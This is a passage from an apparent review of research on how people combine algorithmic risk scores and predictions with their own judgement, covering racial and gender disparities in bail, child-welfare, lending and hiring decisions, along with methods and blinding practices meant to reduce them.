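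To measure this, Green and Chen defined the score's influence on predictions about a defendant as

influence = (t − c) / (r − c)

Here c is the average estimate from people without the score, t is the average from people with it, and r is the score. Suppose people without the score put a defendant's risk at 30%, the score is 40%, and people who see it say 37%. The influence is (37 − 30)/(40 − 30), or 0.7. A value of 0 means people ignored the score, and 1 means they adopted it.

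When the score was lower than the unaided estimate, its influence was about 0.6 for both races. When the score was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. In the example, these influences would raise the estimate to 36.8% for a Black defendant and 35.4% for a white one.

The effect was small in absolute terms. Scores above the unaided estimate raised predictions by an average of 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant when Green and Chen averaged the predictions for each defendant. It was significant when they counted every prediction separately, but that method tends to overstate certainty because many of the predictions concern the same defendant.

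Green and Chen also measured how participants departed from the score. Participants matched it in 40.8% of cases for both races. They went above it in 30.0% of cases for Black defendants and 22.0% for white defendants, and below it in 29.2% and 37.2%, respectively. On average, their estimates were 2.4 points above the score for Black defendants and 0.2 points below it for white defendants. Since the score was calibrated for both races, participants were probably overestimating the risk of Black defendants.

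Race did not significantly predict these departures once Green and Chen accounted for the defendants' other characteristics, so the departures are not evidence of a separate penalty for being Black. Participants went above the score for defendants who were younger, were accused of a violent crime, or had more prior arrests, more convictions or an earlier failure to appear. Black defendants in the pool had an average of 4.2 prior arrests, compared with 2.4 for white defendants, and 33% had missed court before, compared with 19% of white defendants. The score already took these facts into account, so a participant who saw a score of 40% and added ten points for a long record counted the record twice.

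In the analysis of influence, scores above the unaided estimate had more influence on predictions about Black defendants, even after Green and Chen controlled for criminal history. This is some evidence that participants responded directly to race, but the result depends on whether the comparison starts from the unaided estimate or from the score. Hiding race from participants, as in blind review, would not by itself prevent double counting. A fair representation that also altered the criminal record might prevent it, but Green and Chen could not test this because they showed everyone the original profiles.

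Participants also rated how fair the score was. Green and Chen compared these ratings with the difference between the score's false positive rates for Black and white defendants among the 25 defendants each participant had seen. They found no relationship. This is weak evidence that decision-makers fail to notice unfair models, because the score produced only about two false positives in a typical set of 25, which left participants almost nothing to notice. More troubling, the participants who were most confident in their own predictions tended to be less accurate.

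The participants were laypeople. Judges have more experience and may trust scores less. Green and Chen cite a survey in which fewer than 10% of judges thought a statistical tool could predict risk better than they could. But race might matter more in a courtroom, because a judge sees the defendant's name and face, while participants only read the word "black" or "white".

### Caution, income and biased advice

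Green and Chen describe a second experiment in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. Participants predicted either how defendants would behave before trial or whether borrowers would default, and the researchers tried six ways of presenting the score. Nearly all of them made predictions more accurate, but disparate interactions appeared with all six in both settings. Green and Chen (2020) summarise the two experiments in *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* and warn of an "empty cycle of oversight", in which institutions adopt algorithms to improve on human judgement and then rely on the same humans to correct the algorithms.

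A score can also widen a racial gap by making people more sensitive to risk. A judge deciding whether to detain someone has to weigh predicted risk against the defendant's liberty and the harm that jail does. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) had some of their 2,140 lay participants estimate risk and others make decisions, with and without a score. They did not ask anyone to do both, because estimating a defendant's risk could make a person give it more weight in the decision. Instead, they used the average estimate for each defendant as a stand-in for what the decision-makers believed.

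In the pretrial cases, seeing the score lowered participants' average estimate of risk from 40.6% to 38.9%, but it also made their decisions depend more on perceived risk. For a defendant with a perceived risk of 30%, the score reduced the chance of detention by about 6 percentage points, while at 60% it increased the chance by about 9 points. Participants thought Black defendants were riskier on average, so this stronger dependence affected the two races differently.

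Detention rates fell for both races, but fell more for white defendants. Across all decisions, the gap between Black and white detention rates grew from 8.8 to 10.4 points. When the decisions about each defendant are averaged first, the gap grew only from 9.0 to 9.6. In a simulation, Green and Chen attributed 1.9 points of extra disparity to the change in how people weighed risk. Black and white defendants with the same perceived risk had the same chance of detention in the simulation, so the gap could grow even if no one responded to race when deciding.

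The same study included applications for government home-improvement loans. The score reduced the average estimate of default risk from 38.5% to 24.3%, yet the rejection rate barely changed, going from 22.1% to 23.1%. People who saw the score were more cautious. An applicant they judged to have a 30% risk of default had an 18.8% chance of rejection, compared with 8.7% when people made the same judgment without the score. The loan data did not record race, so Green and Chen could not measure a racial gap. But a more cautious lender will tend to reject more people from whichever group it considers riskier.

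Professional judges have also responded to risk scores differently depending on the defendant's group. Green and Chen cite an experiment in which 340 judges sentenced defendants in simulated cases. Seeing a risk score made the judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a well-off one.

These experiments tested whether people add bias to a score that meets some standard of fairness. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people remove bias from unfair advice. Their 528 American participants had four minutes to choose three of five male job candidates to interview. One candidate was plainly unqualified. Of the other four, two were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and separate raters had found their work histories about equally good. Names and membership of student and cultural associations signalled race.

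Participants made one set of choices alone and then received advice they thought came from an AI system. In some cases, the advice favoured white candidates about as strongly as three real language models did when ranking résumés. In others, the researchers reversed this preference or limited the recommendations to one group. The table shows the estimated chance that a participant chose both white candidates and only one of the other two.

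| Whom the advice favoured | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 49% | 41% |
| Neither group | 49% | 54% |
| White candidates, moderately | 75% | 70% |
| White candidates only | 90% | 85% |
| The other group, moderately | 25% | 23% |
| The other group only | 9% | 14% |

Without advice, people showed no clear racial preference, but they followed biased advice whether it favoured white or non-white candidates. The advice influenced even those who called it poor. When the advice for high-status jobs favoured only non-white candidates, people were about 45 percentage points less likely to choose both white candidates than they were without advice.

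Two features of the design made the advice easy to follow. The candidates were equally good, so participants gave up nothing by accepting a recommendation. The most biased advice recommended both members of one group, so accepting it meant choosing a majority from that group. Real recruiters might resist more when the recommendations leave out a better candidate.

Wilson and colleagues also asked some participants to first take an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with ideas such as high status. Taking the test seemed to shift choices by up to 13 points towards candidates who defied the stereotype, although none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Participants' scores did not help predict their choices.

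These results are a good argument for making the model fair even when a person makes the final decision. People's choices stayed balanced when the advice was balanced, but biased advice led people who had shown no bias of their own to discriminate.

### Judges who use their discretion

In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score in every decision about release before trial. According to a study by Stevenson that Green and Chen summarise, the tool recommended release without money bail for 90% of defendants. The actual rate rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back towards its old level. The judges' discretion prevented most of the intended change, and the study found no effect on racial disparities.

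Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared Black and white defendants with identical risk scores and found that recommendations for leniency widened the racial gap in how often they received lenient bail. Stevenson's more reassuring result concerns racial disparities in general, so both findings may be right.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, describe two causes that Albright identified in earlier work on Kentucky. One is that judges in counties with more white residents followed the recommendations more often. This can produce a large gap even if every judge treats both races alike. Suppose that two counties each have 100 defendants with a lenient recommendation:

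| | White defendants | Black defendants | Recommendations the judge follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| First county | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Second county | 20 | 80 | 40% |

If neither judge distinguishes by race, 72 of the 100 white defendants but only 48 of the 100 Black defendants will receive lenient bail, and an audit of either judge alone would find nothing wrong.

The other cause is that judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black. Green and Chen mention a similar pattern in Broward County, Florida, where judges punished Black defendants more harshly than white ones for crossing into a higher risk category.

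Albright points out that a recommendation can change a judge's incentives as well as provide information. A judge who releases someone on the tool's advice may expect less blame if that person commits a crime. If judges feel more protected by the advice in some cases than in others, the same recommendation will have unequal effects.

Judges may also depart from a score because they have other goals. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examines the use of risk scores in sentencing. Judges changed their sentences in response to the scores but systematically deviated from the recommendations, which Stevenson and Doleac take as a sign of other objectives. For example, a judge might be lenient with a young defendant who seems less culpable, even though young people are more likely to reoffend. Using the scores did not detectably improve public safety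 or reduce imprisonment.

The judges did pay attention to the labels. In a 2019 talk about the study, Doleac reported that a score just above the cut-off for "low risk" increased the chance of incarceration by 6 to 7 percentage points. Defendants just above and just below a cut-off are almost equally risky, so the difference probably comes from the label.

Officials vary widely in how often they override a tool and in which direction. According to *Risk Assessment as Policy*, a law article, judges in the sentencing study rejected 57% of recommendations to divert a defendant from prison and 27% of recommendations against diversion. In another criminal setting, judges rejected 12% of recommendations to release and more than half of recommendations to detain. US immigration officers almost never rejected their tool's recommendation to detain someone, which the article suggests may reflect their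 lack of independence. Officials who can't realistically disagree with a tool can't add much bias to its output or remove bias already there.

### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

The most encouraging evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, based on predictions of whether a child will be removed from home or reported again. If the predicted risk of removal is high enough, the screen labels an investigation "mandatory", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip it.

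A technical fault sometimes caused the tool to use wrong data and display the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores to see how workers had responded to the errors. It would have been unethical to run this as an experiment, because researchers would have had to deliberately show false scores in real cases of suspected abuse.

Workers investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the tool was introduced, but their choices followed the scores more closely afterwards, so they did use it. They also resisted some of its errors. They investigated 66% of all reports labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% if the true score was higher and about 30% otherwise.

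Workers only partly resisted the tool's errors. They still investigated most of the reports wrongly labelled "mandatory", although some of these may have warranted investigation anyway, since the displayed score was usually close to the correct one. They were also better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. Their judgement therefore protected families with moderately inflated scores less than it protected children whose risk the tool had underestimated.

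A "correct" score is the one the tool should have displayed, which could still be wrong about a child. But later decisions offer some support for the workers' judgment. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers offered services in more than half of those whose score should have been higher, compared with 15% of the rest.

De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the tool did not significantly reduce or worsen racial disparities. After workers began using it, investigation rates fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. Among the reports that should have had a mandatory label, rates rose for both groups, and slightly more for white children. Judges in Kentucky had departed from their tool in ways that hurt Black defendants, but the workers did not repeat that pattern.

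A later study by Cheng and colleagues found that hotline workers had in fact narrowed racial disparities. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, explain that the workers adjusted how they responded to the scores because they knew that the underlying data might reflect systemic bias. These findings can both be true if they have different baselines. Suppose the investigation rates were as follows:

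| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| Tool alone | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50% | 40% | 10 points |

Comparing the workers' decisions before and after the tool arrived would show no change, but comparing their decisions with the tool's own would show that the workers had halved the gap. A county can use the first comparison to judge whether to adopt the tool, and the second to judge whether to let it decide by itself.

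### When people add bias and when they remove it

People who override a score more often for one group may be biased, or they may know something the score leaves out. Green and Chen's experiment largely rules out the second explanation. Apart from race and gender, the score already used everything participants knew about a defendant, so they had no good reason to go above it more often for Black defendants. But a judge in Kentucky may know details of the alleged crime or of the defendant's life that the score leaves out. If judges override lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants, the records alone can't show how much of the difference is due to prejudice.

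The person making the final decision can know useful things that the software doesn't. Schechtman and colleagues studied advisers at Georgia State University who worked with software that flags students at risk of dropping out. The advisers drew on facts missing from the software's data. One arranged classes close together for a student who could not walk far. About two-thirds of the advisers' actions were of types linked to students' results in ways the available data did not explain. This is consistent with expertise but doesn't prove it, since students who already planned to return were also more likely to ask for help with their timetables. The study does not report whether the advisers' discretion helped some racial groups more than others.

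The Allegheny workers had this kind of knowledge too. They heard the calls and could look up the original records, including data that the tool had misread. Officers who saw only a fair representation might have been unable to catch such errors, because the details that reveal a mistake can also reveal race or poverty. Anyone who removes those details has to weigh any gain against the loss of this check.

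Each type of study has limitations. Online experiments can show that a score changed people's judgements, because participants are randomly assigned to see it or not, but the participants are usually laypeople whose decisions have no real consequences. Before-and-after studies cover real officials, but other changes in policy or in the mix of cases can affect the results. Comparing people just above and just below a cut-off avoids much of this problem, but the results apply only to people near the cut-off.

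A randomised trial in a working court combines real decisions with a proper comparison group. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports such a trial of a pretrial risk score. Schechtman and colleagues call the trial the first of its kind in American criminal justice. Even in a trial like this, researchers can't directly observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so they can more easily learn whether a score changes decisions than whether it makes them fairer.

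The evidence so far suggests that people are most likely to add bias when they adjust a score using facts it already contains. They are most likely to pass on a model's bias when they have little time and no strong reason to prefer another option. They have the best chance of reducing it when they have independent information, know the tool's weaknesses and are free to disagree. But the support for this last claim comes mainly from one county, where the workers had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who have used the scores since they started the job will be as good at noticing when one is wrong.

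## Why a prediction blind to group can leave a biased person biased

The people who used Green and Chen's race-blind risk score may have had their own ideas about what a defendant's race implied. People can't learn from such a score how much otherwise similar members of two groups really differ, so it gives them no reason to revise an exaggerated belief about the difference. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021, revised 2023) model this mathematically in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*. They show that a prediction that uses group membership can narrow the gap between groups in a biased person's decisions, even though it would widen the gap if a computer applied it directly.

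### A loan officer with an exaggerated belief

Suppose a loan officer rates the reliability of applicants who have the same income, job and debts, and differ only in their group. The officer believes group A averages 63 points and group B 57, a gap of 6. The true averages are 64 and 62, a gap of 2.

The officer has not seen the bank's records of 100 similar borrowers, 50 from each group. The bank's software can summarise these records in two ways. A blind prediction averages all 100 records, which gives about 63 for every applicant. A group-aware prediction averages only the records from the applicant's own group, which gives about 64 for group A and 62 for group B.

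The officer combines the prediction with their existing belief and gives more weight to whichever is more precise. The weights depend on σ², which measures how much individuals vary around their group's average, and τ², which measures how unsure the officer is about each average. Suppose σ² is 100 and τ² is 4. Individuals then typically differ from their group's average by 10 points, and the officer expects to be wrong about each average by about 2.

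The blind prediction of 63 is higher than the 60 the officer expected overall. This is evidence that applicants are better than the officer thought, but it doesn't indicate which group is better. The officer is equally unsure about both groups, and each supplied half the records, so both estimates rise by 2 points. The believed gap, δ, stays at 6.

With the group-aware prediction, the officer learns about each group separately. The new estimate for group g is

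estimate(g) = [σ²β(g) + (n/2)τ²ȳ(g)] / [σ² + (n/2)τ²]

where β(g) is the officer's original belief, ȳ(g) is the group's average in the records and n is the number of records. Subtracting the estimate for group B from the one for group A gives the new gap. On average, the gap in the records equals the true gap, Δ, so the expected result is

[σ²δ + (n/2)τ²Δ] / [σ² + (n/2)τ²] = (100 × 6 + 50 × 4 × 2) / (100 + 50 × 4) ≈ 3.3

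The officer's old belief gets a third of the weight and the records get the rest.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True averages | 64 | 62 | 2 |
| Officer alone | 63 | 57 | 6 |
| Officer with blind prediction | 65 | 59 | 6 |
| Officer with group-aware prediction | 63.7 | 60.3 | 3.3 |
| Computer applies blind prediction | 63 | 63 | 0 |
| Computer applies group-aware prediction | 64 | 62 | 2 |

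If the bank lends to anyone rated 60 or higher, the officer will refuse these group B applicants when working alone or with the blind prediction, but approve them with the group-aware one. Gillis and colleagues model ratings rather than yes-or-no decisions, but they don't expect this to change their main conclusions. The most equal option in the table is still to let a computer apply the blind prediction, so the model matters when a person has to make the decision.

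The group-aware prediction also makes the officer more accurate. Excluding unpredictable variation between individuals, the officer's average squared error is 5.4 with the blind prediction and 2.3 with the group-aware one. For a computer, the two predictions are equally accurate in this example, because splitting the records by group makes each average noisier, which cancels the benefit of the extra detail. If the true gap were larger, the computer would face the familiar trade-off, in which the group-aware rule is more accurate but less equal. The officer would face a trade-off between accuracy and equality only if their exaggeration was slight. An officer who believed in a gap of 3, for example, would be a little more accurate with the blind prediction but would keep the larger gap.

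### When the result holds in general

The general theorem drops the assumption that the officer's beliefs follow a bell curve. With enough records from both groups, the group-aware prediction will almost certainly bring the gap the person believes in below δ, while that gap will be at least δ with the blind prediction or no prediction. The main conditions are that the true gap is smaller than δ but not negative, and that the person would still believe in a gap of at least δ after learning the true overall average. A second theorem shows that the group-aware prediction also makes the person more accurate if there is some true gap and neither group is too small a share of the records.

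The condition about the overall average rules out cases where a blind prediction gives information about the gap. For example, the officer might be certain that group A averages 63 but have little idea about group B. On learning that the overall average is 63, the officer would conclude that group B averages 63 too, and would no longer believe there is a gap.

The officer's belief must also not be dogmatic, because no amount of data will change the mind of an officer who is certain that the gap is 6. An officer who is very confident but not certain learns slowly. If τ² were 0.1 instead of 4, the group-aware prediction would reduce the gap only to 5.8, and the bank would need 4,000 records instead of 100 to reduce it to 3.3. The theorem guarantees that enough data will work, but a real lender may not have that much.

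Gillis and colleagues expect similar results when software leaves out close proxies for group. This raises a problem for fair representations, which remove proxies as thoroughly as possible. If the officer can still tell an applicant's group from the original file, a prediction based on a fair representation may leave out the evidence that would have corrected the officer's belief. JDI's *Fairness in AI-Assisted Decisions* (2026), a policy paper from Queen's University in Canada, observes that policy debate still often treats fairness as a property of the model alone, although people and institutions filter its output.

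### Guessing maths scores

Gillis and colleagues tested the idea with 1,241 online participants, who made 14,248 guesses about other people's scores on a six-question maths test and earned more money for accurate guesses. The scores came from an earlier study of 207 men and 189 women, in which women did better on average. Participants saw each test-taker's age and gender, whether the person had a four-year college degree, and an average score for previous test-takers.

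The average covered everyone, people in the same age range, or people with the same age range and level of education. Each version either combined men and women or used only people of the test-taker's gender, which made six conditions. Gillis and colleagues (2022) planned in their preregistration to put 375 participants in each of the two conditions that used age range but not education, and 125 in each of the other four.

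When the averages combined the genders, participants rated men higher than women, though the gap shrank as the averages accounted for age and education. When the averages were specific to gender, there was no clear gap in any version. Participants were still underrating women relative to men, because the women had scored higher.

These comparisons weight the test-takers to match the population they came from, where fewer women than men had a degree. When participants rated men and women of matching ages and education, those who saw the combined averages rated the two genders about equally, and those who saw gender-specific averages rated women higher. Gillis and colleagues therefore caution that participants were not rating women lower than similar men. The participants seem to have misjudged how the relationship between education, age and maths scores differs between men and women.

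For example, if participants add ten points for a degree, and 60% of men but only 40% of women have one, they will rate women two points lower on average even though they rate every matched pair equally. That gap will be a mistake if the degree matters less for women than participants assume.

In the model, the gap is the difference between people who are alike except for their group. Gender-specific averages widened this gap in women's favour, although they also brought the ratings closer to the real scores. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that people learn from group-aware help. It doesn't show that such help corrects an exaggerated belief about otherwise similar men and women, because on average participants did not hold one.

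Gillis and colleagues labelled the experiment "preliminary and incomplete" in the 2023 revision. A conference published an abstract of an earlier version in 2022. Spiess's page on IDEAS/RePEc, an index of economics research, lists the paper only as a working paper, last revised in September 2023. Gillis (2025) presented a version under the same title that models the decision-maker's preferences as well as beliefs.

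### A test that measured beliefs

A later experiment measured participants' beliefs directly. Wömmel (2025), in *On Human Factors in Machine Fairness*, asked 1,251 Americans to hire from eight candidates, four men and four women with matching CVs. Candidates counted as good if they had scored in the top half on a maths and science test, on which men and women had done equally well. Participants estimated each candidate's chance of being good, saw an algorithm's prediction, revised their estimates and decided whom to hire.

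One group learned that the algorithm used gender, and another that it did not. A third learned that it left out whether the candidate was born in an odd or even month, which tested whether people react to any missing information. The predictions were identical in all three groups, so only participants' knowledge of the inputs differed. All the predictions were correct, and they relied mainly on candidates' scores on a similar test. Someone who thinks men are better at maths could reason that a prediction already accounts for this only if the algorithm used gender.

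Most participants had no strong belief of this kind. Before seeing the prediction, about 58% gave men and women similar chances, 20% favoured men and 22% favoured women. Wömmel's main analysis leaves out everyone whose estimates favoured women, however slightly, which reduces the sample to 728. Even among these participants, hiring rates under the blind algorithm were 51.1% for men and 48.6% for women, which was not a significant difference.

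In Wömmel's comparison of matched pairs, the odds that a participant would hire the man but not the equivalent woman were 63% higher when the algorithm ignored gender. Leaving out the month of birth had no significant effect. The increase from ignoring gender seemed larger among people who believed more strongly in men's superiority, as the model would predict, but this pattern was only marginally significant.

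The 63% figure needs careful interpretation because the analysis excludes pairs in which a participant hired only the woman. If people trusted the blind algorithm less and chose more erratically, they would more often hire only the man and also more often hire only the woman, but the analysis would count only the first change. Wömmel's preregistration, *Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), does not mention excluding these pairs or the participants who favoured women.

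There was some sign that participants trusted the blind algorithm less, since they revised their estimates slightly less in response to it. This difference was also only marginally significant, and it was unrelated to their beliefs about gender. Wömmel notes that it departs from the model, in which people respond to a blind prediction as strongly as its content warrants. The reduction looked more like general doubt about an algorithm that lacked a piece of information.

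### Limits of correcting beliefs

Some people discriminate out of preference rather than belief. If the loan officer dislikes group B and takes five points off every member's rating, accurate information will not stop them. About 26% of Wömmel's participants hired at least one candidate whom they thought more likely to fail than succeed. These choices lost them money on average, so their beliefs can't explain them. The choices favoured women more often than men and were about as common whichever algorithm people saw. Preferences can therefore favour either men or women, and may not depend on whether the algorithm is blind to group or aware of it.

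Group-aware predictions can also make an unbiased person less even-handed. In the lending example, an officer who starts out believing there is no gap would end up with a gap of 1.3. A bank would have to know which officers exaggerate before it could tell whether the group-aware version would help, and Wömmel's results suggest that many people don't exaggerate much.

The records may be biased. If past officers marked group B down unfairly, so that the records show a gap of 8 when the real one is 2, an officer who believes the gap is 6 will revise that belief to 7.3. Gillis and colleagues assume the records are unbiased, and acknowledge that excluding group can improve accuracy when they are biased.

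Even an accurate gap may result from past discrimination. Group B might repay slightly less often because lenders charged its members more for decades. An officer who sees the group-aware prediction would then learn to expect exactly that difference, and applicants from group B would still be disadvantaged by it. More records move the officer's gap toward 2, not zero. This is better for applicants from group B than an officer who expects three times the difference, but it is hard to call fair.

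The law is another obstacle. As *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024) explains, American law distinguishes disparate treatment, deliberately treating people differently because they belong to a protected group, from disparate impact, harming a group disproportionately whatever the intention. The group-aware prediction gives two otherwise identical applicants different scores because of their group, which looks like disparate treatment even if the officer's final decisions become more equal. *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (2022) takes the strict view that anti-discrimination law forbids using protected attributes in a model's predictions, even to reduce bias. Wömmel cites Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 as a reason for employers to leave such attributes out.

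Leaving group membership out of a prediction can hurt minority candidates even before a person uses the prediction. In *Hiring as Exploration* (2024), hiding candidates' demographics from a hiring algorithm reduced the Black or Hispanic share of those it selected from 24% to 14%. The share was 10% under human recruiters.

### Learning what a fairer decision-maker would do differently

One could work on the decision-maker instead of changing the prediction. Ravishankar and colleagues do this by comparing actual decisions with fairer ones. In their example, a housing agency gives some applicants a voucher, and the outcome that ultimately matters is whether the applicant finds a home.

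Even if the agency treats both groups equally, they may not be housed at equal rates. Suppose it gives vouchers to 60% of each group, and nobody finds a home without one. If landlords accept 80% of voucher holders from the majority but only 60% from the minority, 48% of the majority and 36% of the minority will be housed. To raise the minority's rate to 48%, the agency would have to give vouchers to 80% of the minority. It can't give the two groups vouchers at different rates if it uses a fair representation that makes its decisions independent of group.

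Ravishankar and colleagues train a small neural network with one layer between the applicant's details and the decision. Most units in this layer learn to reproduce the agency's actual decisions. One extra unit contributes only to the desired decisions, so its weights describe the difference between the two, which the researchers call a representational disparity. Training has four aims:

1. Reduce the gap between groups in the final outcome under the desired decisions.
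2. Keep the extra unit's weights small and mostly zero, so that a person can read them.
3. Reproduce the actual decisions.
4. Predict the outcome from the decision and the applicant's details.

In the simplest case, where the decision depends only on group and the outcome only on the decision, they prove that training from a suitable starting point finds a correction that exactly cancels the bias. If the agency gives vouchers to 50% of the majority and 20% of the minority, the correction multiplies the minority's odds by four, which raises its rate to 50%. When there are other features and group is unrelated to them, the ideal solution still uses a single unit and only the group. But if training gives readability as much weight as equality, the ideal solution may remove only part of the gap, or reduce it by pushing both groups towards all receiving vouchers or none.

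The tests used three standard datasets that contain no later outcome, so Ravishankar and colleagues treated each recorded label as a human decision and simulated what followed. On the Adult income data, with gender as the protected attribute, the remaining gaps in the simulated outcome were as follows:

| Bias in the later step | Ravishankar's method | 2013 prototype method |
|---|---|---|
| Adds to the bias in decisions | 7.0 points | 12.0 points |
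| Partly offsets it | 0.5 | 5.2 |
| Exactly offsets it | 0.4 | 11.1 |
| More than offsets it | 0.5 | 16.7 |
| None | 0.5 | 1.2 |

The large advantages are unsurprising, since the older method cannot account for a later step. Without later bias, it did slightly better on the other two datasets.

In the correction learned on Adult, the extra unit gave most weight to whether a person was recorded as a husband. Among men, 45% of husbands had a high income, compared with 9% of other men, which was similar to the figure for women. In one run, the network roughly halved husbands' odds of a favourable decision. A manager could use this to nudge loan officers, for example by reminding them not to read too much into an applicant being a married man.

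It is less clear that officers should follow such advice. On the other two datasets, the most heavily weighted feature was age, the protected attribute, so the nudge would mean favouring one age group. The advice can also depend on chance, because with different random splits of the same data, the network sometimes raised the worse-off group's chances and sometimes lowered the better-off group's. That difference would matter a great deal to applicants. Ravishankar and colleagues did not test any nudges on people.

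A field trial may show more about whether this kind of help works. Carlana (2026), in *An Algorithmic Approach to Reducing Gender Discrimination*, describes an experiment, scheduled to run from November 2024 to December 2025, on the high-school tracks that teachers recommend to students. It compares two interventions. One should work if teachers misjudge how individual students will perform, and the other if teachers correct their biases best when they consider the diversity of all their recommendations together.

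### Rules that take over some decisions

Wang and Saar-Tsechansky (2020), in *Augmented Fairness*, go further and take some decisions away from the person. Their system looks for types of case in which the person's decisions are biased and replaces those decisions with short rules. One set of rules on the Adult data, where the favourable outcome is a prediction of high income, worked like this:

1. Predict a high income for a wife with at least ten years of education whose degree is not "some college", or for anyone with a PhD and at least 13 years of education.
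2. Otherwise, predict a low income for a divorced person with a high-school degree.
3. Leave everyone else to the original decision-maker.

With these rules, the gap between men and women in equality of opportunity fell from 18 percentage points to 4, while the overall error rate rose from 16% to 17%.

The system needs a record of past decisions and the right answer in some cases, which can be expensive if a panel of experts has to supply it. The person doesn't have to take part in training or give probabilities. A search procedure starts with random combinations of rules, keeps those with the best balance of accuracy and fairness, and recombines them. During the search, it obtains the right answer in cases where the predictions of its best rules are most uncertain. It produces several rule sets, and somebody chooses among them by deciding how much accuracy to give up for fairness.

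Wang and Saar-Tsechansky tested budgets that covered 1%, 10% and 100% of the right answers. Most of the improvement came between 1% and 10%. At every budget, their system offered better combinations of accuracy and fairness than a method from Hardt and colleagues that randomly reverses some decisions to equalise error rates. But the "human" in these tests was a simple statistical model. Real people are less consistent, and they might change how they handle the remaining cases once the others are decided by rules.

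The rules are short enough to be read by an arbiter, who would question the first one. It uses "wife" as a proxy to help women, so it favours only married women. A single woman with the same education gets whatever the biased decision-maker decides, and so does a husband. This would violate individual fairness unless being a wife is relevant to the task.

Wang and Saar-Tsechansky want rules that human experts can understand, vet and approve, but they did not test whether experts would approve their rules. Where the rules apply, the decision is automated, so the person's beliefs and preferences can't affect it. If the person could overrule the rules, that protection would depend on how they used this power.

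## Does showing people only fair data make their decisions fair?

A milder alternative to overruling people is to leave every decision to them but control what they see. Wang and colleagues recommend this for assisted decisions. Their argument takes up only a few sentences, and it has four premises:

1. People add bias to a model's advice even when the model is fair.
2. They can do this because they see the original data, which reveal each person's race or gender.
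3. A readable fair representation can replace the original data.
4. Nobody can infer the protected attribute from the representation.

They conclude that the joint decision should be fair "because there is no way of inferring sensitive attributes", but they did not test this argument with decision-makers.

### What follows if the premises are true

If fairness means demographic parity, the conclusion follows from the definition of independence. Let Z be the fair representation, Ŷ(Z) a prediction based on it, and U everything else that affects the officer's decision, including moods and prejudices. The decision is

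D = h(Z, Ŷ(Z), U)

If Z and U are jointly independent of the protected attribute S, then so is D:

P(D = 1 | S = a) = P(D = 1 | S = b)

An officer could be deeply prejudiced and would still approve both groups at the same rate.

This result depends on two conditions. The first is that the prediction must also come from the corrected data. Ann and Bea, the loan applicants, have real incomes of 80 and 60, which both became 70 after correction. If the software bases its score on their real incomes, Ann will get the higher score. An officer who sees two corrected incomes of 70 with different scores can then work out which applicant belongs to group A.

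The other condition is that both groups face the same mix of decision-makers. Part of the gap in Kentucky arose because Black and white defendants tended to appear before different judges, so altered files would not close a gap like that one.

The guarantee still doesn't cover equality of opportunity, because the altered data may describe the creditworthy members of one group less accurately than those of the other.

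### Is the problem race or the record?

Green and Chen's experiment gives some support to the premise that people add bias, although the effect was small. It is less clear that people add it because they can see race. Participants may have estimated a higher risk than the risk score mainly because they counted criminal records twice.

There are therefore two ways to blind a decision-maker. Hiding the attribute removes only race and the details that reveal it, such as names, from the file. Removing the correlates also alters facts that bear on the decision but differ between groups, such as prior arrests.

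Double counting is a reason to remove the correlates of race. Suppose a reviewer who can't see race adds one percentage point to the risk score for each prior arrest. Black defendants in Green and Chen's pool had 1.8 more prior arrests on average than white defendants, so the reviewer would add an average of 1.8 points more for them. Hiding race doesn't change this gap, but a fair representation that gave both groups the same distribution of arrests would close it.

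But the reviewer would still count arrests twice, and would now overestimate the risk of both groups equally. It might be simpler to tell reviewers that the score already includes arrests, which would address the mistake directly without changing anyone's record.

Employers and prosecutors have tried several kinds of blinding, though none of them corresponds exactly to a fair representation:

| Practice | Race or origin | Facts that differ between groups |
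|---|---|---|
| Ban-the-box laws | Visible, for example in names | Criminal record hidden at first |
| Anonymous résumés | Hidden at first | Mostly visible |
| Race-blind charging | Hidden at first | Mostly visible |
| Fair representation | Hidden | Altered |

### Hiding the record but not the name

*Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (Agan and Starr, 2018) studies ban-the-box laws, which keep questions about criminal records off job application forms. Agan and Starr sent about 15,000 applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after such laws took effect there in 2015. They randomly varied whether the applicant's name suggested he was Black or white and whether he had a felony conviction.

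At companies that had to remove the question, the rates at which employers called applicants back were as follows, according to J-PAL's *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box*, a summary by a research centre that specialises in randomised trials:

| | White applicants | Black applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 11.5% | 10.7% | 0.8 points |
| After the law | 14.8% | 10.4% | 4.4 points |

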